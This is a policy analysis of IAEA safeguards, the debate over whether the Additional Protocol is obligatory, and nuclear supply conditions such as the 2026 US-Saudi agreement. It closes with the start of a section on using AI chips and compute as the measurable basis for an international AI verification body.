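But the evidence came well over a decade after the programme ended. Iran had also tried to clean up the sites, and did not give credible explanations for the particles. The IAEA still could not determine whether the material was outside safeguards. Inspectors also did not learn where to look from the AP. Israel's prime minister had publicly named Turquzabad in September 2018, before they went there. The case shows that complementary access can confirm a suspicion, which is easier than finding an unknown site.

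South Korea's AP produced a quicker result. It entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a very small amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. The experiment seems to have come to light because the government had to prepare a wider declaration. The experiment was far from a weapons programme, though, and South Korea was willing to cooperate.

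Voluntary cooperation can also substitute for an AP. Syria did not have one at the end of 2025, but in June of that year its new leaders had agreed to give the IAEA immediate access to sites relevant to Syria's past nuclear work. The AP matters most for governments that would not volunteer such access but do not want to openly break a binding agreement.

The evidence that the AP deters secret programmes is weaker. The AP should make such a programme harder to run, because a government has to hide its workshops, research and imports as well as its uranium. But states with nothing to hide are the most likely to accept an AP, and a government planning a weapon may not sign one, so a good record among AP states does not show that the AP deterred anyone. Iran's programme in the early 2000s does not show that the AP fails to deter either, since Iran had not yet signed one.

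The IAEA's resources are another limit. It collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua, or only about five for each state where it did field work. It can't find a hidden plant by sampling at random, so it depends on declarations, satellite images and tips to decide where to sample.

The Additional Protocol (AP) also depends on the state letting inspectors in. In North Korea in 1993, an AP would have strengthened the IAEA's legal claim to see the suspected waste sites but would not have made that claim easier to enforce. The IAEA (2026) statement indicates that the agency stopped field verification in Iran in February 2026 and had not resumed it by its June report to the Board. For 2025, the agency could not draw a conclusion even about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared at several of its plants.

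## Whether the Additional Protocol is obligatory

More than forty non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) but no Additional Protocol (AP). Governments disagree about whether these states have further obligations, and the argument is hard to follow because both sides often treat three separate claims as one.

The legal claim is that the NPT already obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept an AP, so a state without one is in breach. A weaker claim, about practice, is that most governments now expect a CSA with an AP as the standard. A third position is a proposal that an AP should become a term of NPT membership, whatever the law is today. One can accept any of these and reject the others. For example, an AP could be standard practice without being a legal obligation.

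### What governments say

Supporters of the AP mostly argue that it is standard practice. In May 2025 the EU, Japan, Australia, the United States and 44 other states submitted the paper *Strengthening the International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards* (2025) to an NPT meeting. They wrote that a CSA and an AP together represent "the current verification standard under article III", and that only the two together let the IAEA "fully achieve the objectives of article III".

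The Vienna Group of Ten, which now has eleven members, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, calls the AP a "long-standing and integral part of the IAEA safeguards system" in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024). The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose twelve members include Japan, Germany, Mexico and Nigeria, takes a similarly strong position in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). It writes that only the combination of a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the AP is "adequate" for achieving the objective of Article III.

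Although the words "under article III" make this sound like a legal claim, the same governments treat the CSA and the AP differently when they ask other states to act. The 2025 paper gives negotiating a safeguards agreement as an example of an NPT obligation, and mentions wider acceptance of the AP separately. The Vienna Group urges states without a CSA to "fulfil their obligations", but doesn't use that phrase about states without an AP. Hardly any government now says outright that a state breaches the NPT by declining an AP.

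The opponents made their case in New York in May 2026, at the review conference that NPT members hold about every five years to assess the treaty. The quotations here come from automatic transcripts, often of an interpreter's words. In the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), Brazil asked for a paragraph reflecting the AP's "voluntary and sovereign nature". Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, called it "counterproductive" to measure the CSA against the AP. Saudi Arabia described the CSA as the framework that is "adequate, as per the Treaty".

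In a transcript from the week before, also by the United Nations (2026), Argentina refused to support the phrase "current verification standard". Russia called the AP "simply an additional tool, as you can see from its name". The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long insisted at the IAEA that voluntary measures must not turn into legal obligations.

Cameroon gave the clearest reason to worry about the word "standard". It feared that even the milder phrase "enhanced verification standard" would make the AP look like an implicit obligation or a condition for nuclear cooperation. The fear is reasonable, since some exporters do want to make the AP a condition for cooperation.

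Both camps are less united than their joint statements suggest. Iraq and the United Arab Emirates signed the 2025 paper, but the Arab Group took the opposite position a year later. Chile, Nigeria and the Philippines belong to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. The United States also signed the 2025 paper, but its planned nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia does not include an AP.

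### From Article III to the Additional Protocol

Few governments assert the legal claim, but the phrase "standard under article III" gets much of its force from it. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Article III requires verification that a state is keeping its promise not to make nuclear weapons.
2. A CSA alone cannot show that the state has hidden nothing.
3. An AP supplies the missing information and access.
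4. A state must therefore accept an AP to fulfil Article III.

Under Article III, safeguards are for "verification of the fulfilment" of a state's obligations. Russia and Iran read this narrowly. Russia's delegate told the conference that comprehensive safeguards agreements did not originally provide for verifying undeclared activities, and that this came later with the Additional Protocol. Iran wanted safeguards to establish only that there was no credible evidence of diversion.

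Russia's account of the history is wrong. The committee that drafted the 1971 model text rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to reported material after Hungary, a Soviet ally at the time, objected to it. So the first premise holds, at least as a statement of the purpose of safeguards.

Saudi Arabia disputes the second premise. It objected to the word "limited" in a draft sentence about the assurance that a CSA gives about undeclared material, and pointed out that these agreements have worked for decades with very few cases of non-compliance. But there would also be few known cases if inspectors seldom found hidden work, and Iraq, for example, had a clean record until 1991.

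Supporters of the AP also overstate their case. Even with an AP, the IAEA cannot show that a state has hidden nothing, and for 2025 it drew the broader conclusion for only a little over half of the states with both agreements. "Fully achieve" is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that a CSA gives the IAEA authority over undeclared material but few practical tools for finding it, and that an AP provides more.

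This distinction between authority and tools matters because opponents can turn the supporters' argument against them. They can say that if the IAEA cannot verify under a CSA that a declaration is complete, then the CSA never required it to try. Russia and Saudi Arabia came close to making this argument in May 2026, when they asked the conference to delete a reference to "the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" from the paragraph on CSAs. The deletion would have left the text describing a weaker CSA than the one states have already accepted.

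Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if a state must also accept whatever measures verification turns out to require. The treaty contains no such provision. Under Article III.1, a state accepts safeguards "as set forth in an agreement" with the IAEA, and the Board has consistently treated a CSA as that agreement. In 1999, two years after it approved the model AP, the Board confirmed that Brazil's existing safeguards agreement met Article III, although Brazil had no AP.

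The missing premise is that every gap in verification creates a new duty. If that were true, even states with an AP would be in breach, and nobody could say in advance what the NPT required. In May 2026, for example, the United States complained that governments had not discussed how to verify Article II, which bans making nuclear weapons. It thought inspectors might otherwise discover a violation only after it had happened. An AP would not close that gap, because it does not require a state to report work on a bomb's explosives or electronics.

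A better legal argument rests on a different phrase in Article III.1, which requires the safeguards agreement to be "in accordance with" the IAEA's Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". The drafters did not limit that system to its 1968 form. If the AP is now an integral part of the system, as the Vienna Group writes, an agreement without an AP arguably no longer meets this requirement.

This argument is ingenious, but under the system the AP is a separate agreement that each state may decline, and a state can follow the system's rules without taking up every option in it. The parties' later practice, which lawyers use to interpret a treaty, also counts heavily against the legal claim. For almost thirty years the parties have encouraged each other to conclude APs, and the Board has never found a state in breach of its obligations merely for not concluding one.

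### Consent and disarmament

The proposal to make the AP a term of membership does not depend on the claim that the AP is already obligatory. If anything, it implies that no such duty exists yet. But a new duty needs consent, and the NPT makes consent hard to obtain.

An amendment to the NPT requires approval by a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board when the proposal circulates. Brazil or Argentina is usually on the Board, and whichever is there could block the amendment alone. Even a successful amendment would bind only the states that ratified it, so a government that refuses an AP could refuse the amendment too.

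Imposing the rule only on newcomers would not help either, because every UN member except India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan has already joined the NPT. An entry condition is most useful when it is set before the members join.

The need for consent explains how a duty could come about, but not whether a government should agree to it. On that question, opponents rely more on fairness. They ask why non-nuclear-weapon states should accept more inspections while the disarmament talks promised in return have stalled.

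Hibbs reports in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* that Brazil's official defence policy ruled out further safeguards commitments without progress on disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states. Egypt's condition was that Israel first join the NPT, which would mean giving up its presumed nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Egypt also asked the conference to repeat an action from 2010, under which CSAs and APs should apply to every state once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. That action concerns future inspections in today's nuclear-weapon states and does not permit other states to delay accepting CSAs and APs until then.

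The complaint about unequal treatment has merit. All five nuclear-weapon states have APs, but theirs contain exceptions that a non-nuclear-weapon state could not have. Hibbs explains that the American AP lets the United States exclude anything it considers significant to national security. The Bush administration told the IAEA that its purpose was to help develop safeguards for other countries, not to account for American material. Disarmament has also gone backwards. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

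Still, withholding an AP is a poor way to press for disarmament. An AP in Brazil would mainly reassure Brazil's neighbours and other non-nuclear-weapon states, which are not the ones failing to disarm. There is no sign that the refusals have persuaded the United States or Russia to give up any warheads. The fairness argument justifies a government in saying that it is not obliged to accept an AP, but it is a much weaker reason for not wanting one.

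Some governments probably also have reasons they mention less often. Hibbs found that opposition in Brazil came especially from the armed forces, which were planning a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil may also have worried about having to account for old nuclear waste. Between 2004 and 2006, the IAEA found discrepancies in Egypt that pointed to possible undeclared work. Without an AP, it could check them only if Egypt chose to let inspectors in. These reasons suggest that progress on disarmament might not be enough to change these governments' minds, though they do not refute the argument from fairness.

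### From "encourages" to "voluntary"

NPT review conferences adopt their conclusions by consensus, so those conclusions are a good record of what members have been willing to say together. The 2000 conference went no further on APs than asking the IAEA and its members to consider a plan for promoting them.

At the 2010 NPT Review Conference, some governments proposed calling the AP an essential component of a CSA, and others wanted to make it a legal obligation. According to Hibbs, the conference endorsed neither idea. Action 28 of its action plan, which the parties adopted by consensus, "encourages" states without an AP to conclude one as soon as possible and to apply it provisionally until it enters into force.

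The 2010 final document also contains a longer review of the treaty, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The conference's president issued this part on his own responsibility, so it carries less weight than the action plan. It calls the AP "the sovereign decision of any State" but a legal obligation once in force. It adds that, where a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an AP, they represent "the enhanced verification standard for that State". The words "for that State" confine the standard to states that have already accepted it. The later phrase "current verification standard under article III" omits that limit.

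The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement on substance, so governments returned to the 2010 wording in 2026. The first draft that year described concluding an AP as a sovereign decision. Brazil and Argentina asked the president to add "voluntary", and the word appeared in the second revision, which delegates debated on 18 May.

| Wording of the second revision | Changes that governments wanted |
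|---|---|
| Concluding an AP is a "voluntary, sovereign decision" | Japan, France and Australia: delete "voluntary" |
| APs are "very important" instruments | Japan: "essential"; Belgium: "essential" or "indispensable" |
| Both agreements are the "enhanced verification standard for that State" | Cameroon: a "comprehensive verification framework" |
| States without an AP should conclude one as soon as possible | Brazil and the Arab Group: delete the paragraph; Cameroon: encourage states to "consider" it |
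| They should do so "in conformity with their national legislation" | Japan: delete; Mexico: keep |

France considered "voluntary" redundant beside "sovereign", and logically it is, since a state that may decide freely may also refuse. But the word could matter in practice, which may explain why governments spent conference time on it. A country without an Additional Protocol could quote "voluntary" to an exporter that demanded one, and Japan presumably wanted to prevent this.

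France also tried to add that only a CSA and an AP together allow the IAEA to draw the broader conclusion. The statement is true, but France had taken the wording from the IAEA's glossary, and Brazil and Egypt refused to accept language from a document that member states had not agreed to.

Basic positions had changed little since 2010, though some governments had become more outspoken. Hibbs wrote in 2012 that Argentina very rarely explained its objection to the AP. In 2026 Argentina explained it repeatedly, even while supporting Western wording on Iran. On the other side, the American delegation asked for no changes to the AP paragraphs on 18 May and concentrated on Iran.

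The second revision was the last draft that delegates went through paragraph by paragraph. On 21 May the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut its 93 operative paragraphs to 45 (Elbahtimy 2026, *One Day To Go*), and another version followed at midnight. Elbahtimy's accounts of these two later texts list many deletions and changes but none concerning the AP, so the AP was probably not among the disputes that decided the outcome.

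The conference ended on 22 May without agreement. Viet said a very important reason was a sentence in the final draft declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that Viet decided not to put the text to the conference.

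Action 28 therefore remains the last wording on the AP that all the parties have accepted. The next review conference is due in 2031, 21 years after they agreed on "encourages".

### Central Asia's obligatory protocol

The AP is obligatory for five countries. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan signed a treaty in 2006 that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Article 8 requires each of them to bring both a CSA and an AP into force within eighteen months of the treaty taking effect. The older zone treaties for Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia and Africa don't require an AP, because their drafters finished before the model AP existed.

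The Central Asian treaty took effect on 21 March 2009, so the deadline was 21 September 2010. Four of the five states already had an AP in force. Judging by Hibbs's lists, Kyrgyzstan's entered into force between July 2011 and February 2012, at least nine months late.

This clause proves little either way about the legal claim. Opponents of the claim could argue that the five would not have needed the clause if Article III already required an AP. But the clause also requires a CSA, which the NPT plainly required of them already, and treaties often repeat existing duties.

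The zone is better evidence about consent, because it shows that governments can make the AP a firm duty by agreeing to do so, without amending the NPT. A member that gave up its AP would breach the zone treaty, but the treaty binds only those five states and places no duty on Brazil. The agreement was also easy to reach, since most of the members had already done what it required.

Other regions have found it harder. Hibbs suggested in 2012 that supporters of the AP help the Southeast Asian states agree on it as a group by 2015, but Malaysia still had no AP in force at the end of 2025.

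Kyrgyzstan also shows a weakness in requiring the AP by name. It has an AP but appears to have kept the original small quantities protocol, so the IAEA draws no safeguards conclusion for it. A rule that requires the AP but leaves in place an old exemption in the CSA can leave inspectors without the basic accounts they need.

### Iran's protocol, on and off

Iran has twice applied the AP without being legally bound by it in the way that Central Asia's states are. It signed in December 2003, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had failed to declare many nuclear activities since 1985. It then acted as if the AP were in force until February 2006, when the Board reported it to the Security Council.

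The second period began in January 2016 under the nuclear deal, in which Iran promised to apply the AP provisionally and to seek its parliament's approval later. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the AP if sanctions relief did not follow, and the government stopped on 23 February 2021.

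If the AP were a duty under Article III, Iran would have breached the NPT that day. Other governments condemned the decision, but they mostly treated it as a breach of the nuclear deal. In Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, the Security Council had decided that Iran "shall" comply with its safeguards agreement, but it used only "calls upon" when it addressed following and ratifying the AP. The Council can order a particular state to accept wider inspections, as it did with Iraq in 1991, so its choice of words was probably deliberate.

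After February 2021, inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants under its CSA, but they lost their access to other locations under the AP. They also lost much of their information about centrifuge production. Each year without that information made it harder to work out how many centrifuges Iran had made and where they were.

The halt to all field inspections since February 2026 is legally different, because the CSA is in force and binds Iran. At the review conference, Iran's delegate spoke of a "legal vacuum" over how to inspect a nuclear site that another country has attacked, and mentioned unexploded munitions and radiation. These dangers are real and could justify delaying a visit to a bombed building. But the model agreement has no clause suspending inspections during a war, and damage at one site would not excuse a state from admitting inspectors to another.

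Iran's case only partly supports making the AP obligatory. A binding agreement did not keep inspectors in the country in 2026, so a binding AP might not have kept them there in 2021 either. But it would have given the Board a clear breach to record in 2021, four years before the Board found Iran in non-compliance on other grounds.

It would also have made the AP less useful as a bargaining chip. Iran gave inspectors wider access when it wanted to calm a crisis or obtain sanctions relief, and withdrew that access when the Board or the United States disappointed it. While its AP was not in force, Iran could do this without openly violating its safeguards agreement.

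## Safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply

Iran accepted wider inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Exporters can also require a country to accept inspections before they sell it nuclear goods. This requirement is called a condition of supply.

A condition of supply binds only states that want to buy nuclear goods, whereas a condition of treaty membership binds every state that joins. Exporting governments enforce a supply condition by refusing export licences, without needing a finding by the IAEA's Board or a vote in the Security Council. But the condition has no effect on a government that needs no imports, and it loses much of its force if another exporter will sell without it.

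### The rule in Article III.2

Article III.2 of the NPT bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. The rule also covers sales to countries outside the treaty, including India and Pakistan, which the treaty counts as non-nuclear-weapon states because neither had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

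The rule adds little if the buyer has a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) in force, but it left a large gap for buyers outside the treaty. The article's phrase "the safeguards required by this Article" could mean safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities in the buyer's country, as in Article III.1. Exporters mostly took it to mean safeguards on only the goods they sold and the material those goods produced.

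Suppose a country outside the NPT mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year and uses all of it in its power reactors. If it imports 100 tonnes under safeguards, inspectors can follow the imported uranium through the reactors, but the country can put its own 100 tonnes into a weapons programme. The exporter has then helped the buyer make weapons while obeying Article III.2. A CSA would close this gap by covering the domestic uranium as well.

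### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the rule of 1992

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. The test led the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) (Arms Control Association, *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker*, 2026). The group now has 48 member governments and adopts its guidelines by consensus. The guidelines are not legally binding, so each government has to apply them through its own export licences.

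| Year | Goods covered | What the buyer must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Items on the NSG's "trigger list" of nuclear material and equipment | Safeguards on the material or plant concerned |
| 1992 | The same list | A CSA in force |
| 2011 | Enrichment and reprocessing technology | A CSA and an Additional Protocol (AP) or, until it has an AP, other safeguards such as an approved regional arrangement |

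Some exporters wanted to require comprehensive safeguards from the start. France, which had not joined the NPT, resisted and went on selling to countries that accepted safeguards only on the goods they bought.

India's Tarapur power station shows how this disagreement played out. The United States had supplied its fuel, but a 1978 US law required comprehensive safeguards in customer countries, and India refused them. France took over the fuel supply in 1982. In 1991 France announced that it would also require comprehensive safeguards for new sales, and it joined the NPT the following year. India then bought fuel from China, which had not yet joined the NSG, and later from Russia, an NSG member. The station kept running, although India never accepted a CSA.

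In 1992, with France no longer objecting and Iraq's secret programme recently exposed, the NSG made a CSA a condition for all trigger-list exports. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2021), a research centre at Columbia University, describes two exceptions. Exporters could still supply items essential for the safe operation of existing plants, and could honour contracts made before 3 April 1992 or, for later members, before they began following the guidelines.

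Suppliers interpreted both exceptions broadly. Russia used the safety clause to justify supplying fuel for Tarapur in 2001. China joined the group in 2004 and reportedly declared that its supply of two power reactors at Chashma in Pakistan predated its membership. In 2010 it announced two more reactors there and said that the old arrangement covered them too. In 2008, at the request of the United States, France, Russia and others, the group added a third exception for exports to safeguarded sites in India.

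These exceptions removed much of the rule's effect. By the end of the 1990s nearly every country except India, Israel and Pakistan had joined the NPT and so owed a CSA anyway. The rule still stopped an NPT member from buying a reactor while its agreement was overdue, but it was needed most for buyers outside the treaty, and two of those three countries found sellers.

### Seven years of talks about the Additional Protocol

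At its 2000 meeting the NSG encouraged states to conclude an AP but did not require one for trade. In 2003 investigators confirmed that Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The next year President George W. Bush called for every country importing items for a civil nuclear programme to have an AP, and for exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it.

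Almost every other member of the group opposed the ban, and by 2008 the United States had given it up. Members then worked on a list of criteria that a buyer of this technology would have to meet. They postponed talks on requiring an AP for all nuclear trade until they had finished the list, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs 2010).

The draft of November 2008 required an AP. Four members held up agreement at different times, for different reasons.

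Brazil refused to sign an AP and did not want the group to require one. In June 2010 its minister for strategic affairs called the AP a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. Argentina had no serious objection but held back out of consideration for Brazil. To satisfy both, the draft accepted an IAEA-approved "regional arrangement" in place of an AP. This meant ABACC, the agency through which the two countries inspect each other.

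The concession annoyed other members and some IAEA officials because it implied that ABACC and an AP were equivalent. Hibbs argued at the time that the exemption would make it harder to persuade other states to accept an AP, and that the group should correct the exemption or set aside the whole draft.

South Africa already had an Additional Protocol and would have met the requirement, but it objected on principle to making trade depend on an agreement that states were free to decline.

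Turkey also had an AP. It first objected in 2009 to a clause that let exporters consider "general conditions of stability and security", because it feared exporters would treat Turkey as part of the Middle East and refuse to sell to it. At the June 2010 meeting it went further and questioned any trade restrictions beyond those in the NPT. Members again failed to agree.

From 2009 the G8 countries applied the draft criteria themselves, which gave most of the leading exporters a common rule while the group was still deadlocked.

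Turkey dropped its objection in early 2011, after the others removed the clause about stability. Hibbs (2011) points out in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* that this changed little, because the final text lets exporters consider "any relevant factors" at their discretion. South Africa was the last to agree, at the group's June meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands.

#### What "pending this" allows

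Under the 2011 rule, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must, among other conditions, belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, have a CSA in force and agree to permanent safeguards on the plant. Under the AP clause, reprinted in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* by Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, suppliers should sell only to a buyer that has both a CSA and an AP in force. "Pending this", a buyer can qualify by applying "appropriate safeguards agreements" with the IAEA, and the clause mentions regional inspection arrangements approved by the Board.

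Jonas and colleagues, one of whom chaired an NSG working body, deny that the rule treats ABACC as equal to an AP. They read "pending this" as expressing a hope that Brazil and Argentina will eventually conclude APs, and they say members accepted ABACC in the meantime because both countries already had the technology and a good record. That hope has not been fulfilled, and the text sets no deadline, so the interim arrangement can last indefinitely.

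The rule's immediate effect was also small. Hibbs notes that since 1978 members had rarely transferred this technology willingly, and when they did, it was mostly to states that already had it. He thought no exporter was likely to sell it to Brazil or Argentina even without the rule. The rule was useful mainly because it gave exporters an agreed reason to refuse a newcomer and made any exception conspicuous.

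### Why ordinary reactor sales need no Additional Protocol

Once members had settled the rule on enrichment, they could return to the larger question of requiring an AP for all nuclear trade, which Brazil had agreed at Noordwijk to keep discussing. Ten years later, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy, members still had no consensus.

One obstacle is that the requirement would cut off some members' own supplies. Argentina, Brazil and Belarus operate power reactors and have no AP in force. Without an exemption, they could not import fuel or parts from other members until they brought an AP into force. Other members would lose customers, as China would in Pakistan. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which South Africa and Belarus belong, also argues that the requirement would violate the promise of peaceful nuclear trade in Article IV of the NPT.

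The centre suggests several ways around these objections. The group could copy the 2011 wording, which would exempt Brazil and Argentina, or it could exempt existing contracts. Either might make agreement easier. But the 2011 wording would repeat the false comparison between ABACC and an AP, and exporters could stretch an exemption for existing contracts, as China did with the 1992 exception in Pakistan.

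### Stricter national rules

A government can set stricter conditions than the NSG's without anyone's consent. Australia, which has some of the world's largest uranium deposits, has required non-nuclear-weapon states that buy its uranium to belong to the NPT since 1977. In 2005 it also required them to have an AP. It later exempted India from the NPT requirement.

The 2005 condition was easy for Australia to adopt because Japan, South Korea and the Euratom states, all important customers, already had APs. For the same reason, it probably changed few governments' behaviour. A country that disliked the condition could buy from Kazakhstan or another producer.

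The United States can offer uranium and the technology used in many foreign reactor designs. Section 123 of its Atomic Energy Act requires a formal agreement with a country, known as a "123 agreement", before major nuclear exports. The law sets nine criteria, listed by the Arms Control Association, which include comprehensive safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states, safeguards on American exports for as long as those exports exist, and American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses the material. The United States can demand its exports back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

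An AP is not one of the nine criteria, but American governments have usually insisted on one. Agreements with Argentina, Brazil and India did not require it. The defence authorisation act for 2020 required the president to explain in a report any new agreement with a country that lacks an AP.

The strictest case is the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, in which the country gave up both enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE also brought an AP into force in December 2010. American officials call this combination the "gold standard", though some use the term only for the ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

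### The agreement with Saudi Arabia

The United States tried for more than a decade to get similar terms from Saudi Arabia. Talks stalled because the kingdom refused to accept an AP or renounce enrichment. In July 2026 the two governments signed a 123 agreement that requires neither, together with a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA would carry out. The safeguards agreement needs approval from the IAEA's Board and must be in place before any nuclear cooperation begins.

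The additional inspections apply only to "covered sites", the places where American and Saudi nuclear cooperation happens.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice visits | Across any nuclear site | At covered sites |
| Fuel-cycle research without nuclear material | The state must declare it | Apparently outside the agreement |
| Uranium mines and mills | The state must declare them, and inspectors may visit | Apparently outside the agreement if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
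| Environmental samples | At particular locations, and over wide areas if the Board approves the method | At particular locations only |
| A question that a visit does not settle | The IAEA may ask to go to other locations | The two governments consult the IAEA on what to do |
| Ten-year fuel-cycle plan | Required | Required |

Saudi Arabia must send the IAEA its first declaration within 180 days and update it every year, which is more than its comprehensive safeguards agreement alone requires. According to ThePrint, Grossi called an Additional Protocol the "ideal setup" but welcomed the extra powers.

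The agreement's enrichment provisions begin with a two-year joint study. Saudi Arabia could then enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments agreed in writing, and enrichment would at first be limited to 5 per cent. A second study could lead to enrichment of up to 20 per cent.

In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) finds these terms better than press leaks had suggested. The joint study also covers conversion, the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment, and he thinks this will keep Saudi Arabia from making large amounts of feed material for a secret plant. The agreement bars the transfer of restricted data, a legal category that includes information about how to enrich uranium. Nephew also argues that the repeated need for American consent gives Washington an effective veto over Saudi projects.

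The strength of that veto is hard to judge because two letters accompanying the agreement are secret. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that if the study goes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium on its own or with another partner after ten years. A plant built without the United States would presumably lie outside the bilateral safeguards agreement. In November 2026 the Arms Control Association urged the Senate to reject the agreement, partly because the IAEA would have no access to Saudi centrifuge research that does not involve uranium.

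The agreement's main weakness is that it adds inspections at the sites where American companies and officials will already be present, but very few in the rest of the country, where a government would be more likely to put a secret plant. There is no evidence that the kingdom has a weapons programme, but the danger is not purely theoretical, because the crown prince has threatened to match any Iranian bomb.

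The agreement is also hard to reconcile with the 2011 rule, which the United States led the NSG to adopt. Signing it does not itself transfer enrichment technology. But if Washington later authorised a transfer while Saudi Arabia still had no AP, American officials might argue that the bilateral agreement counted as "appropriate safeguards" under the rule's words "pending this". That would stretch a phrase written for two countries with a long record of inspecting each other, and Russia or China could make the same argument for their own customers.

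President Trump sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous session, a period longer than 90 calendar days, unless Congress passes a resolution against it and can override a veto. On 1 December, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the resolution's sponsors expected a Senate vote within days. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published two days later by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, still forecast that the agreement would enter into force that month.

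Politics could delay the deal further. Trump declared it "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). The deal's text contains no such condition. If Trump enforces the condition, the United States will have withheld nuclear trade to obtain Saudi recognition of Israel after deciding not to withhold it to obtain an Additional Protocol.

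### Did the conditions change what buyers did?

A buyer has reason to accept inspections if buying the goods with inspections is still better for it than its next-best option. If only one exporter requires inspections, the buyer can often get a similar reactor elsewhere without them, but if every exporter requires them, its only alternative is to go without the reactor.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest success for supply conditions. It bought its reactors from South Korea, but their design uses American technology, so the country also needed an agreement with Washington. It signed its AP in April 2009, a month before the final version of that agreement. But the government had already announced in 2008 that it would renounce enrichment and accept an AP, partly to reassure its neighbours and future suppliers. The American condition may have done more to make this policy binding than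 to persuade the government to adopt it.

Argentina and Brazil may be another success. Germany, which had supplied reactors to both, announced in August 1990 that it would require comprehensive safeguards for new exports. That November the two presidents agreed to negotiate such safeguards with the IAEA. The timing is consistent with German influence, but both governments had their own reasons for wanting inspections and might well have done the same without German pressure.

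A supplier can also set the wrong condition. When Moscow offered North Korea power reactors, it reportedly asked only for NPT membership. If Moscow had demanded that a safeguards agreement be in force before work on the reactors began, it would at least have tested North Korea's intentions sooner.

Supply conditions have failed more clearly where sellers compete. Russia built two power reactors in Belarus and is building a power station in Egypt, though neither customer has an AP in force. Saudi Arabia has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies, which must have made it easier for the country to wait until the United States dropped its demand. In return, the United States got the inspections at covered sites, which Saudi Arabia might not have accepted if its supplier had asked for nothing.

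Defenders of the Saudi agreement say that Russia or China would otherwise supply enrichment technology with fewer safeguards, but this argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), every country that has developed enrichment to make power reactor fuel belongs to the NSG. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has supplied the technology to Saudi Arabia, and that Russia prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, which it could not do if the customer made its own. With so few possible sellers, a common condition on enrichment should be fairly easy to maintain, provided the United States keeps to it.

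Smugglers bypass supply conditions. Khan's customers obtained centrifuge technology without any export licence, so no condition in the NSG's guidelines could have applied to them.

Most states without an AP are not looking to buy power reactors. In June 2021, 57 UN members had no AP in force. Five of them had power reactors operating, under construction or planned, by the IAEA's count, and Egypt and Saudi Arabia were also interested in buying some. An AP condition on reactor sales would have put direct pressure on about seven countries, or one in eight. It would give the other fifty no new reason to sign, but it could still be worth having because the seven include several of the countries where the IAEA would learn most from an AP.

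## What an AI body could ask states to declare and open to inspection

The IAEA's inspectors can count uranium and plutonium, because every nuclear weapon needs one or the other. An AI body would need something similar to measure, and most proposals choose computing power, or "compute". A developer trains a large AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, which gradually adjust billions of internal numbers called weights. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are easier to copy and hide than chips, which have to be manufactured, housed and powered.

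Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can restrict who buys the chips, and that the number of operations in a training run can be measured and roughly indicates what the model can do. Chip production is also concentrated in far fewer places than uranium mining. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore see most new AI chips before anyone bought them.

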